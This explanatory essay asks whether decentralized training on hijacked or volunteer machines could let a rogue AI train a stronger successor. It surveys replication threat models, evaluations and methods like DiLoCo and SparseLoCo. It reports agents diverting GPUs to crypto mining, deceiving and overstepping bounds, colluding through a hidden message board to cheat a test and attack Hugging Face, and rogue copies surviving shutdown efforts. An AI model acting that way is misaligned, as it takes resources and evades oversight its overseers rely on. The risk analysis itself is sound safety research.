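# Decentralized training on compromised or volunteer hardware as a compute source for rogue AI

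## Why would a rogue AI want scattered hardware?

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers in many places, connected by ordinary internet links instead of a datacenter's network. Since 2024, several groups have publicly trained language models this way, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that store what a model has learned). These methods also interest people who study how humans might lose control of AI, because a system that no human controls would have trouble booking ten thousand chips in a datacenter for three months. It might have less trouble gathering many ordinary machines, and if decentralized training works on those, the system could use them to become more capable than it was when it escaped human control.

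A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acquires resources without any human's permission or control. A chatbot that helps a criminal manage a network of infected computers does not count, because a human gives the orders. Computing power helps with nearly any objective, so a system pursuing one without supervision has a reason to gather it. "Want" is shorthand for having that reason and does not assume that the system has desires.

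### Training a model and running one

AI developers use computing power for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters over weeks or months until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, which takes in text and produces more text. Both are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is usually given as its total FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

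By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing one token with the finished model takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the training run takes as much computation as writing 45 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, the datacenter chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent of that peak, a single H100 would need roughly 500 years to train the model, but it could start answering questions with a compact version of the finished model within hours.

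Training on this scale therefore requires many chips that work at once and constantly exchange data. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the chips work through a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights, and synchronize it with the other chips, several times a second. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, told the site that every connection adds a fixed delay. Over long distances even the speed of light matters, since signals in optical fiber travel at only two-thirds of it. This is why developers put the chips in a single building with short cables between them. Erdil thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) on a network of ordinary computers. His reasons are physical and still hold. But he was talking about frontier models, and the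 largest scattered run the article mentions had 10 billion parameters, about a seventh of the present record for such runs.

In the simplest form of training across several sites, each site holds a full copy of the model and sends out an update as large as the model itself after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, each update is 140 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second needs about three hours to send it, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Much of the research on decentralized training is about making these updates smaller or sending them less often.

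Inference needs little bandwidth between machines. If the model fits on one machine, that machine receives a prompt and returns an answer, a few kilobytes each way, and exchanges no data with other machines. Even a model too large for one server can run over fairly modest links. In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a page of his posts on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk roughly estimated the performance of a model of about ten terabytes split among 20 servers with eight H100s each. Each server passes about 32 kilobytes per token to the next, so a link of one gigabyte per second carries at most 30,000 tokens per second. At half that rate, the chips would run at perhaps 20 to 25 percent of capacity. He called the arrangement borderline but probably workable.

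Most importantly, the 20 servers in his example form a closed group. Another 20 could run another copy without any contact between the two groups. The machines in a training run can't be split into independent groups like this, because they must all end up with the same weights. If a machine running its own copy goes offline, the population loses only that copy. But a machine that drops out of a training run can delay all the others, and one that returns corrupted numbers can damage the shared weights.

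### From escape to successor

The threat scenario begins with a model running without supervision. Someone might leak or steal the weights, or take a model that anyone can download and leave it to run on its own. An agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) might also escape from its developer's system. The rogue system then gains computers by theft, persuasion or payment, and can use them to run more copies of itself or try to train a better successor.

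More copies of a rogue AI can do more work. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* (2024), a LessWrong post by Charbel-Raphaël and Épiphanie Gédéon that argues for taking the danger more seriously, describes how the number of copies could grow. If a chip costs one dollar an hour, an agent that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and put the surplus towards another copy, so the population grows exponentially for a while. According to the post, growth would probably plateau at some point, but the system would by then resemble an endemic virus, present everywhere and very hard to eradicate.

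Copying doesn't make a system more capable, however, and companies keep releasing better models. In his reply to the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that to stay relevant, rogue systems would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models. They would have to do this with far less computing power, while operating at the fringes of society and evading attempts to find them and shut them down. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would also have to deceive the police. Ngo granted that a superintelligence could manage this, but he considered the scenario overrated for systems of roughly human ability. He worried more about the millions of possibly misaligned models that humans will deploy on purpose, some of them in very sensitive jobs.

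In the same thread, one commenter agreed with much of what Ngo wrote but thought a replicating system would need only moderate skill at self-improvement, including training successors, before the situation looked frightening. The danger would come if humanity decided to slow AI development, because the rogue systems would not slow down with it. Another commenter guessed that thieves with good enough hacking skills could control more computing power than the laboratories, perhaps over 90 percent of the internet. The commenter gave no evidence, but one can check the guess against what thieves have managed to steal. A third asked why a competent hacker would bother with self-improvement when it could steal the laboratories' progress. That question applies even more strongly to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without stealing anything.

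The argument resumed in 2026, after AI agents had become much better at breaking into computers. *Why autonomous replicating agents are probably not an …* (2026), another LessWrong post, agrees with Ngo and adds an economic reason. Hardware that can run frontier models is valuable, so its owners guard it and notice unauthorized use, which leaves rogue systems with less valuable machines. In the comments, the post's author accepted that some models will manage to run on very inefficient hardware, but denied that they could train or improve on it fast enough to matter at the frontier.

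Some commenters in that discussion had less faith in owners than the author did. One who works in computer security estimated that at least two out of three companies could not hold out for more than a few weeks against a targeted attack by a moderately skilled group, but admitted that the sample was biased because customers tend to call when intruders are already inside. Another described an experiment in which agents running on small open-weight models spread from machine to machine. If a new host was powerful enough, they installed a copy of the model there. Otherwise, they sent their requests back to the parent's copy. The agents multiplied but did not learn, which illustrates how much easier copying is than training. The commenter's larger point was that such agents can do great harm without ever approaching the frontier. That seems right, but it leaves open whether scattered machines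 could produce a stronger model.

A rogue AI would want scattered hardware mostly because the owners of better hardware monitor it. Scattered hardware could come from three sources. Infected machines in homes and offices are numerous, but each is weak and its owner may switch it off at any moment. Hijacked cloud accounts and servers can include datacenter chips, which the AI could use until someone notices the bill. Volunteers might lend their computers, perhaps without knowing that a rogue AI is using them. A rogue AI with money could also buy or rent chips, and estimates of how large a population of rogue AIs might grow usually include that option.

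### How large could a rogue population grow?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published an analysis of rogue replication in November 2024. Its researchers found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying into a large population. They disagreed about whether such agents would ever have more computing power than 10,000 H100 chips.

To see what is at stake in that disagreement, suppose 10,000 H100s train a single model for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak. They perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times as much as in the 70-billion-parameter example above. A rogue system with those chips at one well-connected site could train a serious model. If the chips were spread over thousands of sites, they would fall well short of 40 percent, and how far short would depend largely on the engineering.

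METR nonetheless gave the threat lower priority than others. The dispute about size would be reason enough for that, since a population that stalls below the threshold has only a small fraction of a leading company's compute. Ngo gave another reason to discount the scenario. He wrote that researchers first proposed autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is concrete enough to measure and tends to accompany other dangers, and that people later took it for a threat in its own right.

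Wijk, himself a METR researcher, holds a position that explains some of the disagreement. He thinks that shutting down every rogue operation might be quite hard in a world like today's, even with a concerted government effort, but that limiting their scale is certainly possible. In his view, the world could shut rogue systems out of most of the chip supply, and their position would worsen over time as manufacturers and governments handled new chips more carefully. He expressly declined to claim that rogue systems could take even 5 percent of all GPUs (the graphics processors that run most AI), or enough to compete with a well-resourced legitimate developer. He makes an exception for a world in which legitimate developers slow down or run into obstacles of their own.

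Surviving and growing are different problems for a rogue AI, and Wijk is pessimistic about preventing survival but fairly relaxed about growth. The population he imagines survives because it consists of dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so losing one does not expose the rest. Training a successor makes the difference sharper, because the cells would have to exchange large amounts of data for months and give up much of the separation that protected them. A rogue system could hardly train a model this way while staying scattered enough to be safe, at least with the methods in use before decentralized training.

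### What AI systems have done about computing power

The following cases concern two earlier steps, escaping and acquiring computers. None of them involves an AI training a successor on stolen machines.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on those steps since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. AISI had no evidence at that time of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* breaks the results down by stage for the five best models of the third quarter of 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on the new machines and keeping access to them.

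These figures come from RepliBench, which tests component tasks one at a time and, where it can, simulates payment processors and cloud providers. AISI rightly concludes that a model probably cannot replicate unless it can do all the component tasks, and might still fail even if it can. The results are also a year old, and models have improved a good deal since, so I would not count on them still being weak at the later stages.

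For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Robert Wiblin, who presented the findings on his podcast, said agents might start such a deployment to acquire more computing power, for example.

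METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were strong engineers but noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

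This evidence is better than most, but the companies could redact information and could have withdrawn from the exercise without anyone hearing of it. It also covers a single month, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. A deployment inside an AI company would run on the best hardware in the world, but it would be surrounded by the people best placed to notice it. Scattered hardware would be less capable, but the people around it would be less likely to notice the deployment.

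The clearest report of an AI system taking computing power is *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team on an agent model called ROME. It describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and when the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining, and had once opened an unauthorized connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and neither helped with its assigned tasks.

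Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to a wider public, but its headline goes further than the team's account, which does not describe the model copying its weights anywhere. The team also did not report how many GPUs were involved or how many hours were lost, and its account rests on its own reading of its logs. Still, the agent repurposed chips without instruction, and people discovered this through network traffic. Mining may bring in money, but it does not improve the agent's abilities, and here it took chips away from the training run that was supposed to improve them.

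A larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated. According to Wijk's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. The cheating led to the attack, which about 700 of them joined. The agents also coordinated technical work over several days to trick the program that scored them. Large numbers of agents can evidently organize themselves for a sustained engineering effort, which a rogue training project would need, though these agents were trying to get a better score and used computers that OpenAI was paying for.

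## How can a model be trained over ordinary internet connections?

The simplest form of scattered training is data parallelism, in which every site sends out a full-sized update after each step. Each copy of the model, called a replica, runs on one machine or a group of machines and trains on different text. After each batch of text, a replica computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors. The replicas average their gradients, all make the same change, and begin the next step with identical weights. Home connections are far too slow to exchange a large model's gradients this often.

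Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the communication time needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per entry, one gradient takes up 2.7 terabytes, and each replica must send and receive that much for each update. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, this takes about eight days. All 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years, excluding computation. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes at the same speed, the model could have at most about 600 million parameters, around a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size.

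### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the replicas synchronize far less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023, building on older work in which machines trained separately and periodically averaged their weights. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure concisely in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet.

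All replicas begin a round with the same weights. Each one then takes hundreds of training steps on its own share of the data without contacting the others, using a standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). At the end of the round, each replica subtracts its new weights from its starting weights. The difference, called a pseudo-gradient, is used like a gradient but covers all the steps in the round. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer, the outer one, applies the average to the starting weights. Every replica then loads the result and begins the next round.

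Suppose two replicas start a round with the same weight at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.44 on one replica and 0.48 on the other, so the pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, and their average is 0.04. The simplest outer update subtracts that average and sets the weight to 0.46 on both replicas, which is the mean of the two results. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard's team found that momentum produced a much better model than plain averaging.

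The original experiments used up to 500 local steps per round with only a small loss in performance. In the DeepSeek example, synchronizing every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about eleven. That is still far too long, but it assumes the replicas send full 32-bit pseudo-gradients, which can be made much smaller.

DiLoCo's replicas also have to stop computing while they synchronize, and the usual efficient way of averaging involves all of them at once. Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that the slowest link then delays every replica, and that a single failed link can force them to restart the exchange.

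### Sending less and waiting less

Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, spreads the exchange over the whole round by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronizing them in turn. With 24 fragments and a round of 24 steps, the replicas exchange one fragment after each step, instead of the whole model at the end of the round as in DiLoCo. The total amount of data stays the same, but the connection no longer has to carry it in one burst. The replicas also continue training while a fragment is in transit and merge the averaged version into their weights a few steps later. By then the average is slightly out of date, but this does little harm if the delay is short. With 4-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones, the method needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

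Synchronizing in the background while the replicas compute allows a larger model, but the gain is limited. Epoch AI considers a run whose replicas computed for 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven. With background synchronization, the model could be only two to three times as large, even though synchronizing could take about five times as long without delaying the run. This is because developers would train a larger model on more chips, which would shorten each round of computing and leave less time to synchronize.

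SparseLoCo reduces the data much further by sending only the largest entries of each pseudo-gradient. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the version behind the 72-billion-parameter model that holds the record for scattered training. Write θ for the weights at the start of a round and θᵣ for the weights of replica r after its local steps. The replica computes:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

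sᵣ = Q(Topₖ(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

Δᵣ is the pseudo-gradient, exactly as in DiLoCo. The replica adds it to eᵣ, a store of everything it has not yet sent, after shrinking that store slightly by a factor β of 0.95. Topₖ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and Q rounds the survivors to a few bits. The result, sᵣ, is what the replica transmits. Whatever it did not transmit, including the rounding error, goes back into the store for the next round. All replicas then make the same update:

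new θ = θ − α × (the average of all the sᵣ)

Here α is the outer learning rate, which the team set to 1 for most of the run and lowered to 0.65 near the end, when progress was leveling off.

The store keeps small but persistent changes from disappearing. Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 1 in every round and only entries above 3 are sent. With β at 0.95, the stored total grows from 1 to 1.95, then 2.85, then 3.71, so the replica sends it in the fourth round. Lidin and colleagues describe the compression as free of information loss, which is nearly right. However, old changes fade a little each round, and a weight whose steady change is less than a twentieth of the cutoff never gets sent.

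In the 72-billion-parameter run, each replica divided its weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 entries from each. Every entry took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so positions made up most of the traffic. Each block therefore took 896 bits to send, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send all its entries at 32 bits each. The replicas also took 30 local steps per round. In the DeepSeek example, one compressed update would be about 18 gigabytes, and all the uploads in the run would take about 220 days at 60 megabits per second.

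Downloads are a bigger obstacle. Each replica fetches the compressed updates of all the others, so its downloads grow with the number of replicas. This is manageable with 20 replicas, but with 1,000, each replica of the 72-billion-parameter model would have to download about two terabytes per round. A central machine could add up the updates before sending them out, but different replicas select different entries, so the sum would be much less sparse than each individual update.

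Lidin and colleagues report that their replicas spent an average of 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. These figures are hard to reconcile. One compressed update of the model is about two gigabytes, which takes almost two and a half minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the other 19 updates at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. A run with those delays would still be workable, with the chips busy about 60 percent of the time, but the reported 70 seconds is weak evidence of what an ordinary connection can do.

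### Carrying on without the stragglers

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both train in rounds, and a replica that finishes a round late either delays the others or misses its turn. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, Google, April 2026) describes a version without shared rounds, in which replicas never wait for one another. Each trains at its own speed and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which holds the official copy of the weights.

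When a fragment of the model is due for synchronization, the syncer waits until a minimum number of replicas have reported, then waits slightly longer to include more, for as long as it can without delaying any replica. It collects the fragment from those replicas, averages the changes and sends the new version to all replicas. Replicas that have processed more text since the last exchange get more weight in the average, especially if they did so in few steps. The syncer leaves out an offline replica until it returns.

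The short extra wait mattered in a test with eight replicas on two generations of Google's chips. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time and the model scored an average of 54.4 on text benchmarks. Proceeding as soon as one replica reported kept the chips busy all the time but lowered the score to 51.4. Adding the extra wait kept the chips busy and raised the score to 55.3.

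The team also simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds. With eight replicas, 88 percent of the computing time went into useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that can shrink and regrow after a failure. Model quality was about the same. But these replicas were large groups of chips on Google's own network, and the syncer ran on especially stable machines. Home computers that their owners turn off at night would drop out far more often than once a year. A rogue AI would also have to protect the syncer, since the replicas cannot reconcile their weights without it.

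Koneputugodage and colleagues instead avoid exact synchronization. In one variant of their method, replicas pair off at random and each pair averages its weights. One round roughly halves the squared distance between the replicas and their overall average. If a connection fails, the round still goes ahead, but the replicas' weights end up slightly further apart than they otherwise would. In another variant, all replicas average their weights in the background during the next round of training, so training never pauses. In a simplified mathematical setting, the limit on how far the replicas can drift apart with this variant is twice DiLoCo's, regardless of their number. The researchers tested these ideas on models of up to about a billion parameters, without compressing the updates.

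### Splitting the model across machines

In all these methods, each replica must hold the whole model, which takes powerful hardware when the model is large. Each replica in the 72-billion-parameter run had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 datacenter chips. A home computer has far too little graphics memory to hold a model that size, so it could take part only by holding a piece of it.

In pipeline parallelism, machines divide up the model's layers. The first machine runs a batch of text through the first few layers and sends the intermediate results, or activations, to the next machine, which runs them through the following layers. This continues until the last machine compares the model's prediction with the real text. Error signals then travel back through the machines, and each machine uses them to compute the gradients for its own layers. The gradients can stay on that machine, but activations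 and error signals cross the internet for every batch.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pluralis built on this principle and used to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The system divides the model into seven stages, each with many interchangeable machines, or workers. Separate coordinating programs route each piece of text through the stages. At every stage they choose an available worker, preferring fast ones, and skip any that don't respond. Workers keep nothing in memory between the forward and backward passes, so they repeat their part of the forward computation when the error signal comes back. This takes extra computation but makes workers easier to replace.

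Large models are in at least one respect easier to spread over slow links than small ones, because a pipeline's computation grows faster than its traffic as the model gets wider. Max Ryabinin and colleagues called this the square-cube law in their 2023 work on SWARM, an earlier system of this kind. If d is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token as it passes between layers, then a stage with L layers has about 12Ld² weights. The computation per token is proportional to the number of weights, but the stage sends on only d numbers per token. Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic and quadruples the computation, so each machine needs half as much bandwidth per unit of computing.

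The advantage has a limit because larger models need more stages. Developers usually make a model deeper as they make it wider, and each machine's memory limits how many layers it can hold. If the number of stages stayed the same, the ratio of computation to traffic would improve with the square of the width. In Pluralis's system, every batch returns to the coordinating program between stages, so each additional stage adds another round trip over the internet. Avraham and colleagues found that delays and the type of graphics card limited the speed of their run, while bandwidth above the minimum made little difference. DiLoCo is much less sensitive to delay because its replicas communicate so rarely that an extra tenth of a second does not matter.

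Even with this advantage, an 8-billion-parameter model produces too much traffic for a home connection. The signal for each token consists of 5,120 numbers (the model's width), which take up about 20 kilobytes at 32 bits each, and a batch comes to hundreds of megabits at every boundary between stages. Pluralis cuts this about 100 times by constraining the model so that the signals between stages lie in a small subspace. Locating a point in a room takes three numbers, but two are enough if you know the point lies on a particular tabletop. Similarly, the constrained model needs to send only about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. An earlier model with a width of 2,048 needed 40, so the compression seems to improve as models grow, but the team does not claim a general rule from two models.

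Workers at the same stage must also keep their weights similar. Each worker updates its weights using its own gradients, and every 20 steps the workers average a different 5 percent of their weights, covering every weight once in 400 steps. The averaging runs in the background, so each worker has taken another step or two by the time it finishes. The worker then adds the correction to its current weights.

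Avraham and colleagues calculated that a contributor would need about 113 megabits per second if the averaging used 16-bit numbers and 186 if it used 32-bit ones. In simulations, averaging rounds failed less than 15 percent of the time at 200 megabits per second and more often at 100 or 50. So this system needs considerably more than the 60 megabits per second that Epoch AI takes as a typical home upload speed. It also relied on Pluralis's own machines to run the first and last stages and do all the averaging, because a contributor that disappeared mid-round could have spoiled the result for everyone else. With that help, the run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a comparable run on H100s in one place.

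### The cost in quality

That 63 percent measures speed. Scattered training can also produce a worse model from the same amount of computation, and this loss is harder to see because the chips may be fully busy throughout. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator that estimates it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and fitted the simulator to published experiments. Its main outputs are amounts of computation: how much a run in one place would need to match the scattered one. To calculate them, it multiplies the scattered run's total FLOP by an efficiency between 0 and 1. An efficiency of 0.5 means that a scattered run must spend twice as many FLOP as a run in one place to get the same result. The efficiency is the product of four factors:

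efficiency = synchronization × compression × replicas × activations

The synchronization factor accounts for the loss from each node training alone for many steps between synchronizations. It equals 1 − a × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of local steps per round and a is a coefficient that shrinks as models get larger. For a model with 250 billion parameters, a is about 0.05, so 50 local steps give a factor of about 0.91. In the runs that Rahman modeled, this loss was between 2 and 10 percent.

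Compression reduces training efficiency even less. Rahman sets this factor at 0.99 for updates compressed to 1/150 of their original size, based on the results of the 72-billion-parameter run.

The replica factor, which ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, causes most of the reduction. Replicas that train on different data can settle on different solutions, and the average of two good solutions may be a bad one. Rahman describes the model's errors as a landscape in which lower ground means fewer errors. If two replicas descend parallel valleys with a hill between them, averaging their updates may put the model on the hill. The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as models get larger, because replicas of larger models seem to follow more similar paths.

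The activation factor applies only when a replica is split into a pipeline. It reflects the damage from compressing the signals between stages. This damage accumulates from stage to stage. On cautious assumptions, an eight-stage pipeline has a factor of about 0.56.

The simulator gives an overall efficiency of about 0.60 with seven replicas and about 0.15 with 625. Almost all of the decline comes from the replica factor, which by calculation falls from roughly 0.65 to 0.16.

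Epoch AI made a simpler estimate, which it calls naive. In 2025 experiments, Zachary Charles and colleagues found that going from one replica to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 replicas need about six times as much computation as a run in one place. The table applies the same rule to the replica counts in Rahman's results.

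| Replicas | Datacenter chips per replica | Efficiency in the simulator | Efficiency if each eightfold increase costs 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 34 | 16 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 16 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 625 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The simulator's estimates are clearly more pessimistic, and the gap widens with more replicas. Its rows do not form a single curve, because the last uses a larger model and different chips, and the last two average their updates in groups. The first two rows are directly comparable, with the same chips, model size and 19 local steps. Between them, hardware increases almost fivefold but useful work only threefold. If efficiency kept falling at that rate, it would be about 0.07 at 10,000 replicas, a penalty of about fifteenfold rather than sixfold.

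Synchronizing more often reduces the penalty, since replicas have less time to drift apart. In one of Rahman's configurations, 16 replicas with gigabit connections synchronize every two steps and reach an efficiency of 0.82. Frequent synchronization probably also explains the 0.42 efficiency of a pipelined configuration with 2,880 nodes of 16 chips each, paired into 1,440 replicas that synchronize every three steps. A slow connection therefore reduces the quality of training as well as its speed, because replicas have to work alone for longer, which does more harm when there are more of them.

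Memory causes a separate loss. Any amount of computation has a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. If a replica has too little memory for a model of the right size, the run has to use the extra computation to train a smaller model on more text, with diminishing returns. Rahman applies a further factor for this, 0.96 for the run with seven replicas and 0.32 for the run with 625. Combined with the earlier losses, this leaves only about 5 percent of the larger run's computation effective. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh when the imbalance is moderate, because companies often train small models for longer on purpose to make them cheaper to run. But the imbalance in the larger run is severe, since its model trains on 26 times the ideal amount of text.

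The simulator also optimistically assumes that there is always enough fresh text and that all replicas finish each round at the same time. The second assumption is much more realistic for a company with identical racks than for a rogue AI using whatever machines it can get.

More importantly, nobody has measured the replica penalty anywhere near these scales. Rahman acknowledges that the central parts of the model are based on experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The 625 replicas in the last row are 39 times the most tested in those experiments, and 10,000 would be 625 times as many. Epoch AI's estimate is not an independent check, because it and Rahman's model both draw on the experiments by Charles and colleagues.

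Newer methods may do better than these fits suggest. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss of quality with eight replicas in models of up to 9 billion parameters, where Epoch AI's rule would predict a loss equivalent to a third of the computation. They also had the syncer average the sizes and directions of updates separately, and report that this helped as they added replicas. These results are encouraging for training on a few large, well-equipped sites, but much less informative about a rogue AI with thousands of small ones. Avraham and colleagues, who have worked with the smallest machines, warn that their background averaging limits how many workers can share a stage, and that making the model larger does not lift that limit.

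## What have open internet training runs achieved?

The methods described so far have produced working language models, but their quality varies widely. The table compares four pretraining runs, which built a model from scratch on a large body of general text instead of refining an existing model.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines | Who could join | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
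| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes of eight H100s | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not given | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 contributing peers, each with at least eight B200s | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
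| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 44 operator nodes and about 60 contributor nodes, one chip each | Anyone with the hardware, for the middle stages | Training loss only |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from high-school mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Lidin and colleagues scored the first three models under one procedure, but had to use different software for Consilience because of its design. Avraham and colleagues measured the FLOP figure for Pluralis-8B. The other three FLOP figures are estimates based on the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

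In 90 days, the 10,000 H100s that METR's researchers disagreed about would perform about 65 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs.

### Two runs with approved participants

The company Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1 and chose who could take part. The nodes used DiLoCo with 100 local steps per round, and their chips were busy 82 percent of the time.

Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta trained in a datacenter in 2023, is a fair comparison for INTELLECT-1, though it took about 40 percent more computation. INTELLECT-1 came within two points of it on four of seven benchmarks and trailed by six to nine points on the other three, including MMLU. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall ability matched that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation. The three models learned from different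 data, so these comparisons are loose, but they suggest that spreading the training over about a dozen sites did not greatly reduce the model's ability.

Consilience 40B used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and scored lower on all seven benchmarks. Its MMLU score is what guessing would produce. Nous Research developed the model and trained it on its own network, Psyche. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested was last updated on 14 August 2025, according to the Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face page. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research calls Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run up to then, by both model and dataset size. It describes the run as proof that such training was possible and announces a move "from provability to performance."

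That move included smaller experiments to find a better mix of training data, and further training of a 36-billion-parameter model that ByteDance had released. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a later run of the second kind, on 24 Psyche nodes. Nobody has separated the effects of data, training recipe and network on Consilience's poor scores. But the case is a reason not to judge these projects by parameters or FLOP alone. A rogue AI could use months of stolen computing to train a large model that is worse than a small one anyone can download.

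### A large model from strangers' servers

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that decentralized training can produce a good model. Covenant AI, the company behind it, let anyone join the training run through a public blockchain without prior approval. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, the generation of datacenter chips after the H100.

In every round, the peers trained for 20 minutes and uploaded their compressed updates to commercial cloud storage. A program called the validator then chose up to 20 updates, which all the peers downloaded and applied. To evaluate an update, the validator measured the model's errors on a small sample of text before and after applying it. It also checked whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text. If it didn't, the peer had probably copied someone else's work. The system scaled each update against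 the median size so that no single peer could dominate the average.

Because of this openness, roughly 30 percent of the submitted work went unused. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The rest failed the checks or were surplus, since Covenant AI kept a few spare peers to replace any that dropped out. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. Participation was lower than the team had planned for, so it held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps and trained for longer. The run took about three months, with 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each.

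Lidin and colleagues report that synchronizing took 70 seconds per round, which left the chips computing 94.5 percent of the time. But the batch size and round length imply that each B200 performed only about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s while computing, roughly a quarter of its rated peak.

The 70 seconds still look far too short for connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. The limits may have applied to each chip instead, which would have given a peer with eight chips 4 gigabits per second down and 880 megabits up. We calculate that such a peer could have uploaded its own two-gigabyte update in 18 seconds and, in an average round, downloaded the others in about 64. If the uploads and downloads overlapped, the total would be close to 70 seconds.

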